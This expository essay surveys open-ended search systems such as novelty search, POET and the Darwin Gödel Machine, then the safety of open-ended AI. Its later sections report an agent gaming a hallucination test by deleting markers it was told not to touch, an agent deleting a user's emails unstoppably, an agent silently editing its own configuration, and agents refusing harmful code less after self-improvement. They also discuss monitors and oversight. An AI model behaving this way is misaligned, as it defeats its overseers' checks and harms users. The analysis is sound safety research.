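Taylor sees two ways to provide the richness in software. A designer can write more complicated laws into the simulated world or open it to outside resources. Taylor's example of the second is a population of stock-trading agents that can find new data sources on the internet and learn to use them.

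## Open-ended search with selection kept outside the population

If the richness of a world matters more than who does the selecting, a designer could control selection and still get a continuing supply of new forms. Several systems test this, each using a program written by the researchers to select which individuals to keep and copy. If any of these systems kept producing new adaptive forms, that would count against the claim that evaluation has to come from inside the population.

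### Rewarding whatever is new

Novelty search is the oldest of these systems. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) present it as a way around deception, where rewarding progress toward a goal leads the search into a dead end. They compare deception to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull and loosens only if you first push your fingers together.

The designer chooses a way to describe behaviour and a way to measure the distance between two descriptions. The program then scores each individual $x$ by its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

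$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past individuals that were unusually novel when they appeared. Because of the archive, a lineage gains little by returning to an old behaviour. A two-legged robot, for example, earns a high score at first by falling over in a new way. Once the population has tried all the simple ways of falling, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

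In their best-known experiment, neural networks steered simulated robots through a maze, and the program recorded only where each robot ended up. Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with the same algorithm rewarding robots for finishing near the goal, and with random selection. These are the shares of runs in which a robot reached the goal:

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
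|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, a robot has to move away from the goal before it can reach it, and rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing parents at random. Novelty search kept its advantage under large changes in how the designer described behaviour, though a misleading description made it much less successful. Recording 200 positions along a robot's path instead of one made little difference. With a grid so coarse that it distinguished only 16 behaviours, the search took about three times as long but still solved the maze. When the description was the robot's distance from the goal, the search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places were treated as the same.

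Novelty search is less reliable in harder mazes. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it solved a very hard maze in 85 of 100 runs and an extremely hard one in 48, while selection for closeness to the goal solved neither. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) questions whether objectives themselves are to blame for such failures. It splits the usual score into separate scores for different regions of the maze and considers them one at a time when selecting parents. With 16 or 64 partial scores, this method did better than MAP-Elites, which explicitly preserves diversity by keeping the best individual of each type. The trouble in the original experiment may have come from combining everything into one score.

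These experiments are evidence about solving problems. A run ends when a robot reaches the goal, so it can't show whether novelty would have continued. In a closed maze, novelty could not have continued for long, at least by this measure, because robots would eventually have stopped almost everywhere. With two walls missing, robots had plenty of new places to stop, but most of them were outside the maze.

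Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that their view of open-endedness is simpler than most of the field's. It requires only that new forms keep appearing, while the more common definition also requires them to be adaptive. Their reason is that some biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, argue that complexity in nature grows largely through random change, and that selection can even hold it back. If that is right, a search that aims directly for novelty leaves out a part of natural evolution that wasn't driving innovation. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that this view of biology is controversial.

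### Problems that change along with their solvers

POET gets around the limits of a fixed maze by inventing new problems as it goes. Its population consists of pairs, each with an obstacle course and a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. A run starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats three steps:

1. The program mutates courses whose walkers already do well, changing the height of stumps, the width of gaps or the roughness of the ground. It tries a walker on each new course and rejects the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it prefers those least like earlier courses. When the population is full, the oldest course makes way.
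2. It trains every walker on its own course, by testing 512 random variations of the network and shifting the network towards the ones that score well.
3. From time to time, it tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The third step, transfer, mattered a lot. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET generated a new course from the flat one by adding small stumps, and a copy of the walker kept tripping on them and eventually learned to stand up. A copy of this upright walker then moved back to the flat course, replaced the croucher, and developed a faster gait than the croucher found even with 3,000 further iterations of training. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved no courses in the most difficult category.

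They also tried to match POET's results without using POET. On three courses that POET had solved, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, they trained new walkers from scratch with the same training method. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while a course counts as solved at 230. A walker loses 100 points for falling, so these walkers learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle. Training walkers on gradually harder courses worked for many of the easier targets but failed on the harder ones, even with as much computation as POET had used.

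This comparison favours POET somewhat, because all the targets were courses POET had already solved. POET might also fail on a hard course chosen by someone else, and Wang and colleagues say it isn't guaranteed to reach any particular target.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) introduced a count called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, to measure whether invention continues. A new course counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy when judged against every walker from the run so far, including retired ones, and the system later solves it. If old walkers could already handle every new course, the count would stop rising.

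The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. An enhanced version's count was still rising after 60,000, though a little more slowly in the second half, in runs that took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The enhanced version draws its terrain with a neural network that can grow, so it can produce almost any shape of ground, whereas the original had a short list of obstacles with adjustable sizes. It also judges novelty by comparing how the walkers rank on each course, rather than by comparing the courses' settings, so a course counts as different if it suits different walkers.

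The two versions differ in several ways, so comparing them can't by itself show which change kept the count rising. But Wang and colleagues also tried the new novelty measure with the old list of obstacles, which gave the same range of courses as before and used about 82% more computation. The terrain is therefore the more likely cause, which fits Taylor's view that the higher grades of novelty depend on a world's materials and laws. POET stalled because it ran out of obstacles, and the same kind of outside selection continued for much longer in a richer world.

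It is less clear that Enhanced POET is open-ended. Every course is a strip of ground that a walker crosses from left to right, so most of the novelty is exploratory. ANNECS also has no counterpart to the neutral shadow used in activity statistics, and it counts a course that requires a slightly different gait the same as one that requires a new way of moving. Wang and colleagues expect the count to flatten eventually because obstacle courses can vary only so much, but they attribute this to the domain and describe the algorithm itself as "arguably unbounded".

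POET, too, is only a partial counterexample to the claim about endogenous fitness. Its designers set the limits of 50 and 300, the reward for walking and the training method. But whether a course passes the filter depends on what the walkers can do at the time, much as a maze's survival in minimal criterion coevolution depends on the networks. POET's success is therefore compatible with the view that evaluation must depend on the rest of the population. It is harder to reconcile with the view that organisms must reproduce themselves, because POET's walkers and courses don't do their own copying.

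### Language models that rewrite programs

Most mutations to a computer program break it, which is partly why Ray gave Tierra its own language. Language models can propose changes that are much more likely to work, because they have learned from code that people wrote. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a person supplies a program and an automatic test that scores it. Language models suggest edits, the test scores the results, and the system bases later edits on the better programs. It discovered a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. AlphaEvolve can find unexpected solutions, but a person has to choose each problem and write the test for it.

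The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applies a similar process to the program that does the editing. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

A run begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and edit code. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changes, but the agent can rewrite the rest of its own code, including its tools and workflow. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system tests the offspring on a coding benchmark and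 adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents had improved their editing tools and started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The changes also helped with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With it, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

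Zhang and colleagues also tested the system without its archive. Each agent then built on the latest version, and one bad change made further progress harder. The full system could recover from such changes, and the lineage of its best SWE-bench agent includes two dips in performance. The evolution of EQU in Avida also included harmful mutations.

In another version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the original agent made all the changes to other agents, so improvements never affected how the next generation was produced. Progress soon tapered off. This is close to a comparison between self-reproduction and copying by the system, and self-reproduction did better, although it had been a handicap in the polynomial soup. The results probably differ because agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine make their offspring by editing code, which is also the skill the benchmark tests, while being able to square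 a number did not help a program in the soup copy itself.

In Taylor's terms, much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's reproduction happens inside the system and its evaluation happens outside, as with bacteria bred for a task. Its objective, the benchmark score, is also fixed, so if the machine proved to be open-ended, even the weakest version of the necessity claim would be wrong. But a run produces only 80 new agents and takes about two weeks on SWE-bench, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether longer runs would bring further gains. They also suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, "as in true open-ended processes".

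Later systems have made more of the process editable. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two of them. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, which is a little closer to fitness in biology.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn test results into an instruction for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure part of the program that the agent can edit. Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot and much better outside coding, at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. They also added lasting memory and performance tracking to their own programs. Agents evolved on those two non-coding tasks were then good at producing agents for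 a third, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes hyperagents as part of a group of "fully open-ended systems", but Zhang and colleagues, who designed hyperagents, say their results don't yet establish unbounded improvement. In their main experiments, people still fixed the tasks, the evaluation and the way the system chose parents. The team reports only preliminary work on letting the system improve that choice.

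### A definition that leaves out evolution

Whether any of these systems is open-ended also depends on the definition. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system produces. The system produces a series of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$, such as organisms, designs or scientific papers. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, $X_T$, with error $\ell(t,T)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over chance.

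The system is *novel* if, however far ahead the observer looks, something less predictable is still to come:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if it meets both conditions. A television that shows random noise fails the first, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to new and unrelated kinds of noise, it fails the second, because seeing the earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict the next.

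Neither condition involves organisms, reproduction or selection. Hughes and colleagues say that, compared with Soros and Stanley's four conditions, their definition relaxes the requirement that the system be evolutionary. One of their main examples is AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing against itself. Its successive strategies surprised human experts, who could still learn from them. AlphaGo had a fixed objective, to win at Go, so by this definition even the weakest version of the necessity claim is false.

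Defenders of endogenous fitness can fairly reply that their claim was about open-ended *evolution*, so a Go program is not a counterexample. But this reply narrows their argument, which was supposed to explain why artificial systems stop producing new things. If a system without endogenous fitness can keep producing them, the explanation has to be more specific to evolution than its supporters usually make it.

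Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions for open-endedness only up to some time limit. They classify AdA, an agent trained on a very large range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, as finitely open-ended because novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They expect POET to level off once its walkers can cross every possible terrain. AlphaGo would not surprise an observer who knew perfect play. These systems are therefore open-ended for a while and to some observers, which is a much weaker property than artificial life researchers have in mind when they point to life on Earth.

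The definition is also easier to satisfy than it looks. Suppose a number changes at every step by a random amount, with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. The best prediction of any later value is the current one, and the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = (T-t)\,\sigma^2$$

Suppose an observer predicts a random walk's position at time $T$ from its positions up to time $t$. The prediction error grows as $T$ moves further into the future, so the position is novel, and shrinks as $t$ gets closer to $T$, so it is also learnable. The walk is therefore open-ended for an observer who cares about its position, even though nothing in it adapts.

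Hughes and colleagues could answer that the observer chooses the measure of error, and that no sensible observer would choose this one. But then the observer's interests mostly determine what counts as open-ended. Their explanation of why POET qualifies has the same weakness. They attribute its novelty to mutation and its learnability to the small size of each mutation, but courses that mutated without selection would also be novel and learnable. Activity statistics use a neutral shadow to remove this kind of drift.

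### What counts as intrinsic

The word "intrinsic" has shifted in a similar way. In *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), Lorantos and Spector evolved Lenia patterns and ranked them by three criteria. A neural network reduces each pattern to a short list of numbers. A pattern does well if its numbers stay steady over time, differ from the average of other patterns, and resemble those of few earlier patterns. The program compares patterns on all three criteria at once and favours those that few archived patterns beat overall.

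Lorantos and Spector call these criteria intrinsic fitness objectives, meaning that the current population shapes the fitness landscape and there is no predetermined goal. They give novelty search as an earlier example of intrinsic evolution. Taylor classes novelty search as extrinsic, and by his reasoning all three Lenia criteria are extrinsic too. Lorantos and Spector use "intrinsic" for scores that depend on the population, while Taylor uses it for evaluation done by the system's own parts. A reader who missed this difference could take the Lenia experiment as support for endogenous fitness, even though its designers wrote every criterion.

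The experiment is weak evidence in any case. It compared 50 runs that ranked patterns by all three criteria with 50 that ranked them by steadiness alone. Using all three criteria raised the variety of the final patterns by 0.91% and their total mass by 0.73%, and lowered their complexity by 1.06%. These differences are statistically significant but tiny. Both kinds of run used an algorithm that already encourages diversity, which may have left little for the extra criteria to add. Lorantos and Spector leave the standard tests of open-endedness, including activity statistics, to future work.

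### Is the designer's measure a ceiling?

The main objection to all these systems is that a measure fixed in advance limits what they can produce. This follows from Taylor's point that a process run by outside code can change only in the ways the code provides. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to the original POET, whose measure of novelty depended only on a fixed list of obstacle settings.

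A benchmark is the clearest case because it has a top score, and an agent that reaches it has nothing more to gain. Higher scores may stop reflecting real improvement well before then if the remaining tasks are badly written or the agents learn tricks that work only on the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains did carry over to Polyglot, a benchmark it had not trained on. Its best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% there, about twice the original agent's 14.2%, so the system was still learning something more general when the run ended.

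A measure of novelty has no top score, but it can miss some kinds of novelty. The maze program recorded where a robot stopped, so it could not have detected an entirely new way of moving that ended in a familiar place. Some researchers now use a language model to judge whether something is interesting, a criterion that is much harder to exhaust than a list of coordinates. But a model that never changes still applies a fixed standard. Hughes and colleagues argue that current language models are not open-ended themselves, because they learn from a fixed set of data. They note that developers periodically retrain these models on new data. A judge that was updated as the system produced new things would limit the search less, though someone would still have to decide what it should learn from.

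Enhanced POET has a fixed rule that a new course should rank the walkers differently from existing courses, but courses can differ in more ways as new walkers appear. The rule doesn't depend on stumps or gaps, and would work just as well for swimming or climbing. A fixed rule can therefore detect kinds of novelty that its designers never thought of, provided that it refers to the population. This weakens Taylor's argument as an objection to outside evaluation in particular, though he is still right that the rule itself can't evolve.

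The objection also applies to worlds with endogenous fitness. Geb's agents have five actions however they are selected, and Tierra's programs have 32 instructions. The laws a designer writes for a world are as fixed as a novelty measure. A supporter of endogenous fitness has to show that a fixed measure imposes a lower ceiling than fixed laws do, and that evolution would reach that ceiling first. So far, the stalls seen under outside selection don't support this. The original POET ran out of new terrain, and Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's levelling off to the limited richness of its tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

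It isn't yet clear whether the Darwin Gödel Machine will be held back first by its unchanging language model, which limits what the agents can do, or by its benchmark, which limits what the system rewards. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the language model and suggest that later versions could retrain it as part of the process. That would remove the limit set by the model but not the one set by the benchmark.

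### Which kind of system stalls sooner

Systems have stalled under both kinds of selection. The original POET and AdA levelled off with selection imposed from outside, and Tierra and the Tree of Life Simulation did no better with selection left to the organisms. Lehman and Stanley reported in 2011 that innovation also appears to slow down in PolyWorld, a simulated ecology where agents have only to survive. They cited the difficulties of such worlds as one motivation for novelty search.

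Geb and Enhanced POET have the best claims to have kept producing novelty, but their results don't show which did better. Channon counted useful rules in the agents' genotypes and subtracted the number expected by chance, while Wang and colleagues counted solved obstacle courses without correcting for chance. Geb has no courses to count, and it would take some work to define a neutral shadow for POET to provide a chance baseline, because training changes the walkers between mutations. Even a shared measure would not isolate the effect of selecting inside or outside the population, because the systems also differ in their worlds, their organisms and the amount of computation they used.

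One experiment comes closer to a comparison on equal terms. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022) object that novelty search needs a supervisor to calculate how unusual each agent is, whereas in nature the environment rewards organisms for being different. Their alternative, Sugar Search, scatters pieces of "sugar" at random through a maze. Only the first agent to reach a piece gets credit for it, so an agent that follows others gets nothing. Agents therefore benefit from going somewhere new, although the program never measures novelty.

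Herel and colleagues compared this with novelty search and with a reward for closeness to the goal, using the same neural networks, population size and mazes, which they modelled on those of Lehman and Stanley. Each method had 50 runs per maze:

| Maze | Closeness to the goal | Novelty score | Competition for sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hard | 0 | 23 | 35 |
| Super-hard | 0 | 14 | 24 |

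Sugar Search, which uses competition for sugar, did significantly better than the novelty score in the hard maze, but the difference was not statistically significant in the super-hard maze. It also needs no archive and no calculation of distances between behaviours.

This is some evidence for letting the population shape its own rewards. If competition for a resource can replace a novelty measure, the designer no longer has to get that measure right or worry that it will limit what evolves. But the designers still placed the sugar, and the program counted what each agent had collected, kept the top 10% and mutated the rest. Banzhaf and colleagues' complaint about renaming a score as energy applies here, because the experiment compares two ways of calculating a score, with selection outside the population in both.

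It also measures success at reaching a goal, and a method that is better at getting through a maze may be no better at producing new forms after a million generations. A direct test would use one world and one kind of organism, with parents chosen by encounters between organisms in some runs and by a novelty score in others. Every run would need the same number of births, and a neutral shadow to subtract whatever chance alone would have produced. Geb would suit this test well because code outside its agents already does the copying, so only the rule for choosing parents would have to change.

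## Why open-ended search is hard to control whoever does the selecting

POET and AlphaEvolve choose what to copy by rules their designers control, but the designers can't know in advance what the search will find. People run such searches to get results they would not have thought of themselves. Some of those results could be harmful in ways nobody thought to rule out, whether fitness is endogenous or comes from a designer's score.

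In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) raised the control of open-ended search as a problem for AI safety, the field that tries to stop AI systems from behaving in ways their designers didn't intend. They use "open-ended search" for any process meant to produce continual innovation, whether by evolution or another kind of learning. They ask whether people can constrain such a search so that its products are safe, but offer few confident answers.

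### Rewarding a process instead of a product

In most machine learning, the designer knows what they want and can score it fairly directly. A program that sorts images, for example, scores higher for sorting more of them correctly. The designer of an open-ended search can't do this, because they would have to know the discovery beforehand to describe it. The reward is instead a guess about which conditions will lead to good discoveries.

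Ecoffet and colleagues therefore distinguish three things. The *ideal objective* is what the designer wants, which normally includes not harming anyone. The *explicit incentives* are what the search rewards. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also have *agent incentives*, the things they come to pursue.

Biological evolution shows how far apart the ideal objective, the explicit incentive and the agents' own goals can be. Suppose evolution's ideal objective had been to create beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with intelligence. Humans pursue food and sex, which used to lead reliably to reproduction. But they now use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

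Ordinary training can go wrong in similar ways. A robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt again. But Ecoffet and colleagues suggest the problem may be worse in open-ended search because the reward is so indirect. They compare the designer to the regulator of an economy.

Ecoffet and colleagues are less worried than most safety researchers about agents that depart from the incentives that produced them. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life came from people going beyond evolution's incentive to reproduce, so it may even be desirable for evolved agents to go beyond their own incentives. This is not very reassuring, because humans approve of the outcome by human values. A designer who wanted only descendants would see birth control as a failure, and people might feel the same about an AI system that went beyond the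 incentives they gave it. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that safety may depend on whether evolved agents respect the moral worth of humans. They think this may be more likely if moral realism, the disputed view that some ethical rules are objective facts, is true, since capable reasoners might then arrive at the same rules.

### Looking for new behaviour without crashing

An obvious remedy is to forbid harmful results. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a small test of how well this can work, which they call selective discovery. A novelty search must find as many new robot behaviors as possible without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall.

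A program can easily discard robots that have crashed, but to prevent a crash it has to predict how a robot will behave before running it. Its predictions will usually be best for robots similar to those it has already tried. A cautious program will therefore reject unfamiliar robots, which are also the ones most likely to do something new.

The need for caution grows with the length of the search. If each trial independently has a probability $p$ of ending in a crash, the chance of at least one crash in $n$ trials is

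$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, a crash within 1,000 trials is almost certain. To keep the total risk over those trials below 5%, $p$ would have to be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. An open-ended search has no last trial, so any constant risk per trial, however small, eventually adds up to a high total risk.

This is why control and creativity seem to conflict. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two societies trying to develop some technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell each other. The second would probably make much less progress, but the first might also discover and publish better ways to make weapons. The comparison is a metaphor and provides no evidence about how much a given amount of control reduces creativity. An experimenter could get some evidence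 from the wall-avoiding robots by counting the behaviours that the search loses.

A more demanding version uses MAP-Elites. The designer lists wanted and unwanted types of individual, and the search has to find good examples of the wanted types without ever finding a good example of an unwanted one. It might do this by avoiding types that resemble the unwanted ones. But even a perfect result would cover only the dangers the designer had listed.

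### How predictable are the results?

Control would be easier if open-ended searches tended to reach similar results. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while, then continuing it several times from the same point with different random numbers. The further the copies diverge, the more the outcome depends on accidents that no designer could foresee. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) applies such replays to evolutionary search.

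Some experiments have found that outcomes are partly repeatable. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) had 914 different self-copying programs compete in a single Avida population and repeated the contest 200 times. More than half the time, the most abundant program at the end descended from one of the three fittest starters. The Core War experiments also produced warriors that behaved more and more alike across runs. But these results concern which ancestor wins or how well a warrior fights, and they give little reason to think anyone could have predicted a new way of life, such as parasitism in Tierra.

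Animal breeding offers some encouragement. People turned wolves into dogs, and breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve. One difference is that the foxes reproduced only when their breeders let them, while the bees and toads were loose and reproducing by themselves before anyone could correct the mistake.

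Ecoffet and colleagues also propose automatic methods for working out how evolved agents function, because a search for new kinds of neural network could produce one as hard to understand as a brain. For POET, they suggest moving the walkers into a second, more realistic simulation to see whether their skills still work there. This would be a less expensive substitute for testing them in the real world.

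### Which of the risks are new

Hughes and colleagues include several familiar risks in their account of open-ended AI. One is specification gaming, where a system scores well without doing what the designer wanted. Another is goal misgeneralization, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behavior in new situations. Both also occur in ordinary training. They hope that existing methods for safe exploration will help, since open-ended search is an aggressive form of exploration.

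Some other problems are more specific to open-endedness. When an ordinary system misbehaves, its designers can modify its objective, but an open-ended system often has no well-defined objective to modify, and it is unpredictable by design. People may also stop understanding what it produces, and then they can't oversee it. Finally, systems that are safe separately may cause problems together.

Hughes and colleagues want systems that explain their discoveries to people and draw attention to unexpected ones that might matter. They don't regard this as a sacrifice because, by their definition, a system that humans can no longer learn from is no longer open-ended for humans. But the definition doesn't remove the possible loss, since a search that people can follow could still miss valuable discoveries that people can't understand.

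Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety research must come before anyone deploys open-ended agents on a large scale. They adopt the same definition and conclude from its novelty condition that unpredictability is unavoidable. They then define the risk of an artifact $A$ as

$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$$

where $h$ is the harm it would do and $M_t$ is what the observer has learned by time $t$. An artifact is acceptable if its risk is below some threshold. But artifacts that pass today may not represent those that come later, so testing a system once before its release isn't enough.

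This is a good reason to keep testing, but unpredictability doesn't by itself imply danger. A program could keep drawing novel, learnable pictures without drawing a harmful one. Harm depends on what the artifacts can do in the world, which the definition of open-endedness leaves out. Sheth and colleagues similarly note that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and human values.

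They also name problems that they consider distinctive of open-ended systems. A system's values may shift as it changes, and people may be unable to trace how a result came about, because small early accidents can have large effects. Tracing a result is easier when a designer runs the process. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, for instance, records every agent's parent and every change to its code, though people may still not be able to tell from a full record why a change worked.

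For oversight, Sheth and colleagues suggest automatic monitors that use few resources and pass doubtful cases to monitors that use more, overseers that evolve along with the system, and limits on how much more complex each new artifact may be. They also want testers to attack the whole process instead of one finished model. They present these as directions for research and test none of them.

### Where there is data

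Most of the evidence in Sheth and colleagues' paper comes from reported incidents with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's behalf. When one agent's working memory filled up, it lost an instruction to ask for confirmation and began deleting the user's emails. The user could not stop it remotely. Another scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

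Neither report describes a search for novelty. The email incident could happen to any agent that forgets an instruction during a long task. The configuration incident is more relevant because the agent changed something that guided its later behaviour.

In one experiment from *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past attempts and consults them on new tasks. They asked it to write harmful code before and after it had worked through software problems for three rounds. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although nobody had rewarded it for being less careful. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

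When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, the refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%. In a customer service simulation, the agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, then suddenly began offering refunds too freely.

These results show that improving an agent at one thing can make it less safe at another. They are weaker evidence about evolution, because the coding experiment compared an agent with memories to one without. Coding advice written by a person might have reduced refusals just as much. The agents were also improving at set tasks, so the experiments don't show what a longer search for novelty would do.

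*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a failure in a system whose designers ran the selection. Given a very long input, the language model inside the agents sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running the command. The researchers wanted agents that prevented this. Their test added markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool, then checked whether the model had imitated the markers in its ordinary text. One agent earned a perfect score after two modifications in its lineage by removing the markers, which it had been told not to change, rather than by solving the problem. The test's code was hidden from the agents, and such tricks were more frequent when they could see it.

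This is specification gaming, which also occurs in systems that aren't open-ended. But it is a clear case of external selection producing something its designers did not want.

### Limiting outputs, resources or copying

Whether control reduces creativity depends on what people control. They can limit what a search may produce, what it may use, or who may make copies:

| Limit on | Example | Effect on the search |
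|---|---|---|
| Outputs | robots must stay inside the maze | excludes some results, and perhaps the steps that lead to others |
| Resources | fixed computing time, no network access | shortens the search or removes materials it could use |
| Copying | only the researchers' program can start a new agent | need not exclude any design |

Limits on outputs narrow the search most directly. The strictest colour rule in Chromaria left most colours unexplored. But a narrower search can be more productive. Novelty search did better, for instance, when Lehman and Stanley discarded robots that left the maze. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019) reports that novelty search for computer programs often produced huge variety without finding a solution, because there are too many ways for a program with a hundred outputs to differ from earlier ones without performing well.

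A wide search can also make the test that guides it unreliable. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a better test score is enough to justify a change only if the range of designs an agent can reach stays limited relative to the available data. If an agent tries 1,000 useless changes, and each has a 1% chance of looking like an improvement on a small test, about ten will pass.

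Designers can also limit which results they accept without limiting which ones reproduce. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) evolves spaceship designs in two populations, one for designs that satisfy every rule and one for designs that break at least one. Designs that break rules are selected to reproduce by how close they are to satisfying them, and any offspring that satisfies every rule moves to the other population. This exchange makes both populations more diverse. A lineage can pass through forbidden designs on the way to permitted ones, but this doesn't help if producing a forbidden design is itself dangerous.

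Limits on resources can contain a harmful result that nobody foresaw. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs its agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, and the related *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also cuts off all network access. A bad change can still pass from an agent to its descendants inside the isolated environment.

Isolating a system limits its open-endedness if open-endedness depends on a rich world, as several of the stalled systems suggest. Taylor's stock-trading agents could not look for new sources of data without the internet. Isolation also protects people only until they take a result out and use it, and they may do so without recognising that it is harmful.

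Limits on copying seem to hinder open-ended search the least. POET, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine all found things their designers had not anticipated, although the researchers' programs controlled all reproduction. In the polynomial soup, programs even solved more tasks when the system copied them. The Darwin Gödel Machine did progress further when agents wrote their own offspring's code, but the agents could do this without controlling whether the offspring ran or reproduced.

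If open-ended evolution requires self-reproduction, central control of copying would eventually limit novelty. No experiment has yet shown such a limit. If a designer uses that control to apply a very strict rule about what gets copied, the resulting loss of variety comes from the rule, not from the control itself.

These differences make a single fixed trade-off doubtful. Sheth and colleagues describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. As an example, they report that OpenClaw gained over 300,000 users within 60 days, its registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and an audit of the registry found 512 vulnerabilities. This suggests that growth outpaced security, but it doesn't show that fixing the vulnerabilities would have reduced novelty. A carelessly built system could probably improve on all three.

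The trade-off is more plausible for a system that can revise its own standards of success. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that the mechanism that would make such a system open-ended would also make it hard to constrain. A rule that forbids certain outputs has to describe them, and the system could develop kinds of output that the description doesn't cover. This argument is about future systems, and existing ones such as POET don't test it because their standards are fixed.

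### Surprising results and uncontrolled copying

Even if a person had to approve every copy in an open-ended search for new chemicals, the search could still find a poison, and the person might approve it without realising what it was. Control over copying would let people stop the search once they noticed, but they would need some other way to know what to look for.

Selection for replication is a different hazard. It favours variants because they get themselves copied, whether or not they are useful to anyone else. It requires variants that can influence how often they are copied, but it doesn't require open-ended novelty. For example, a population of computer worms could become harder to remove through small changes in how they spread, without producing a new kind of program.

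*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. A statement by HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, about the paper recommends keeping the reproduction of AI systems under central human control. That would help prevent an ecosystem scenario, but breeders would still get surprising results.

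The two hazards can overlap when a variant gets copied more by fooling whoever selects it. The agent that removed the markers from its log became a more likely parent without becoming more useful. But the researchers' program made every copy, so they could have ended that lineage by switching the program off.

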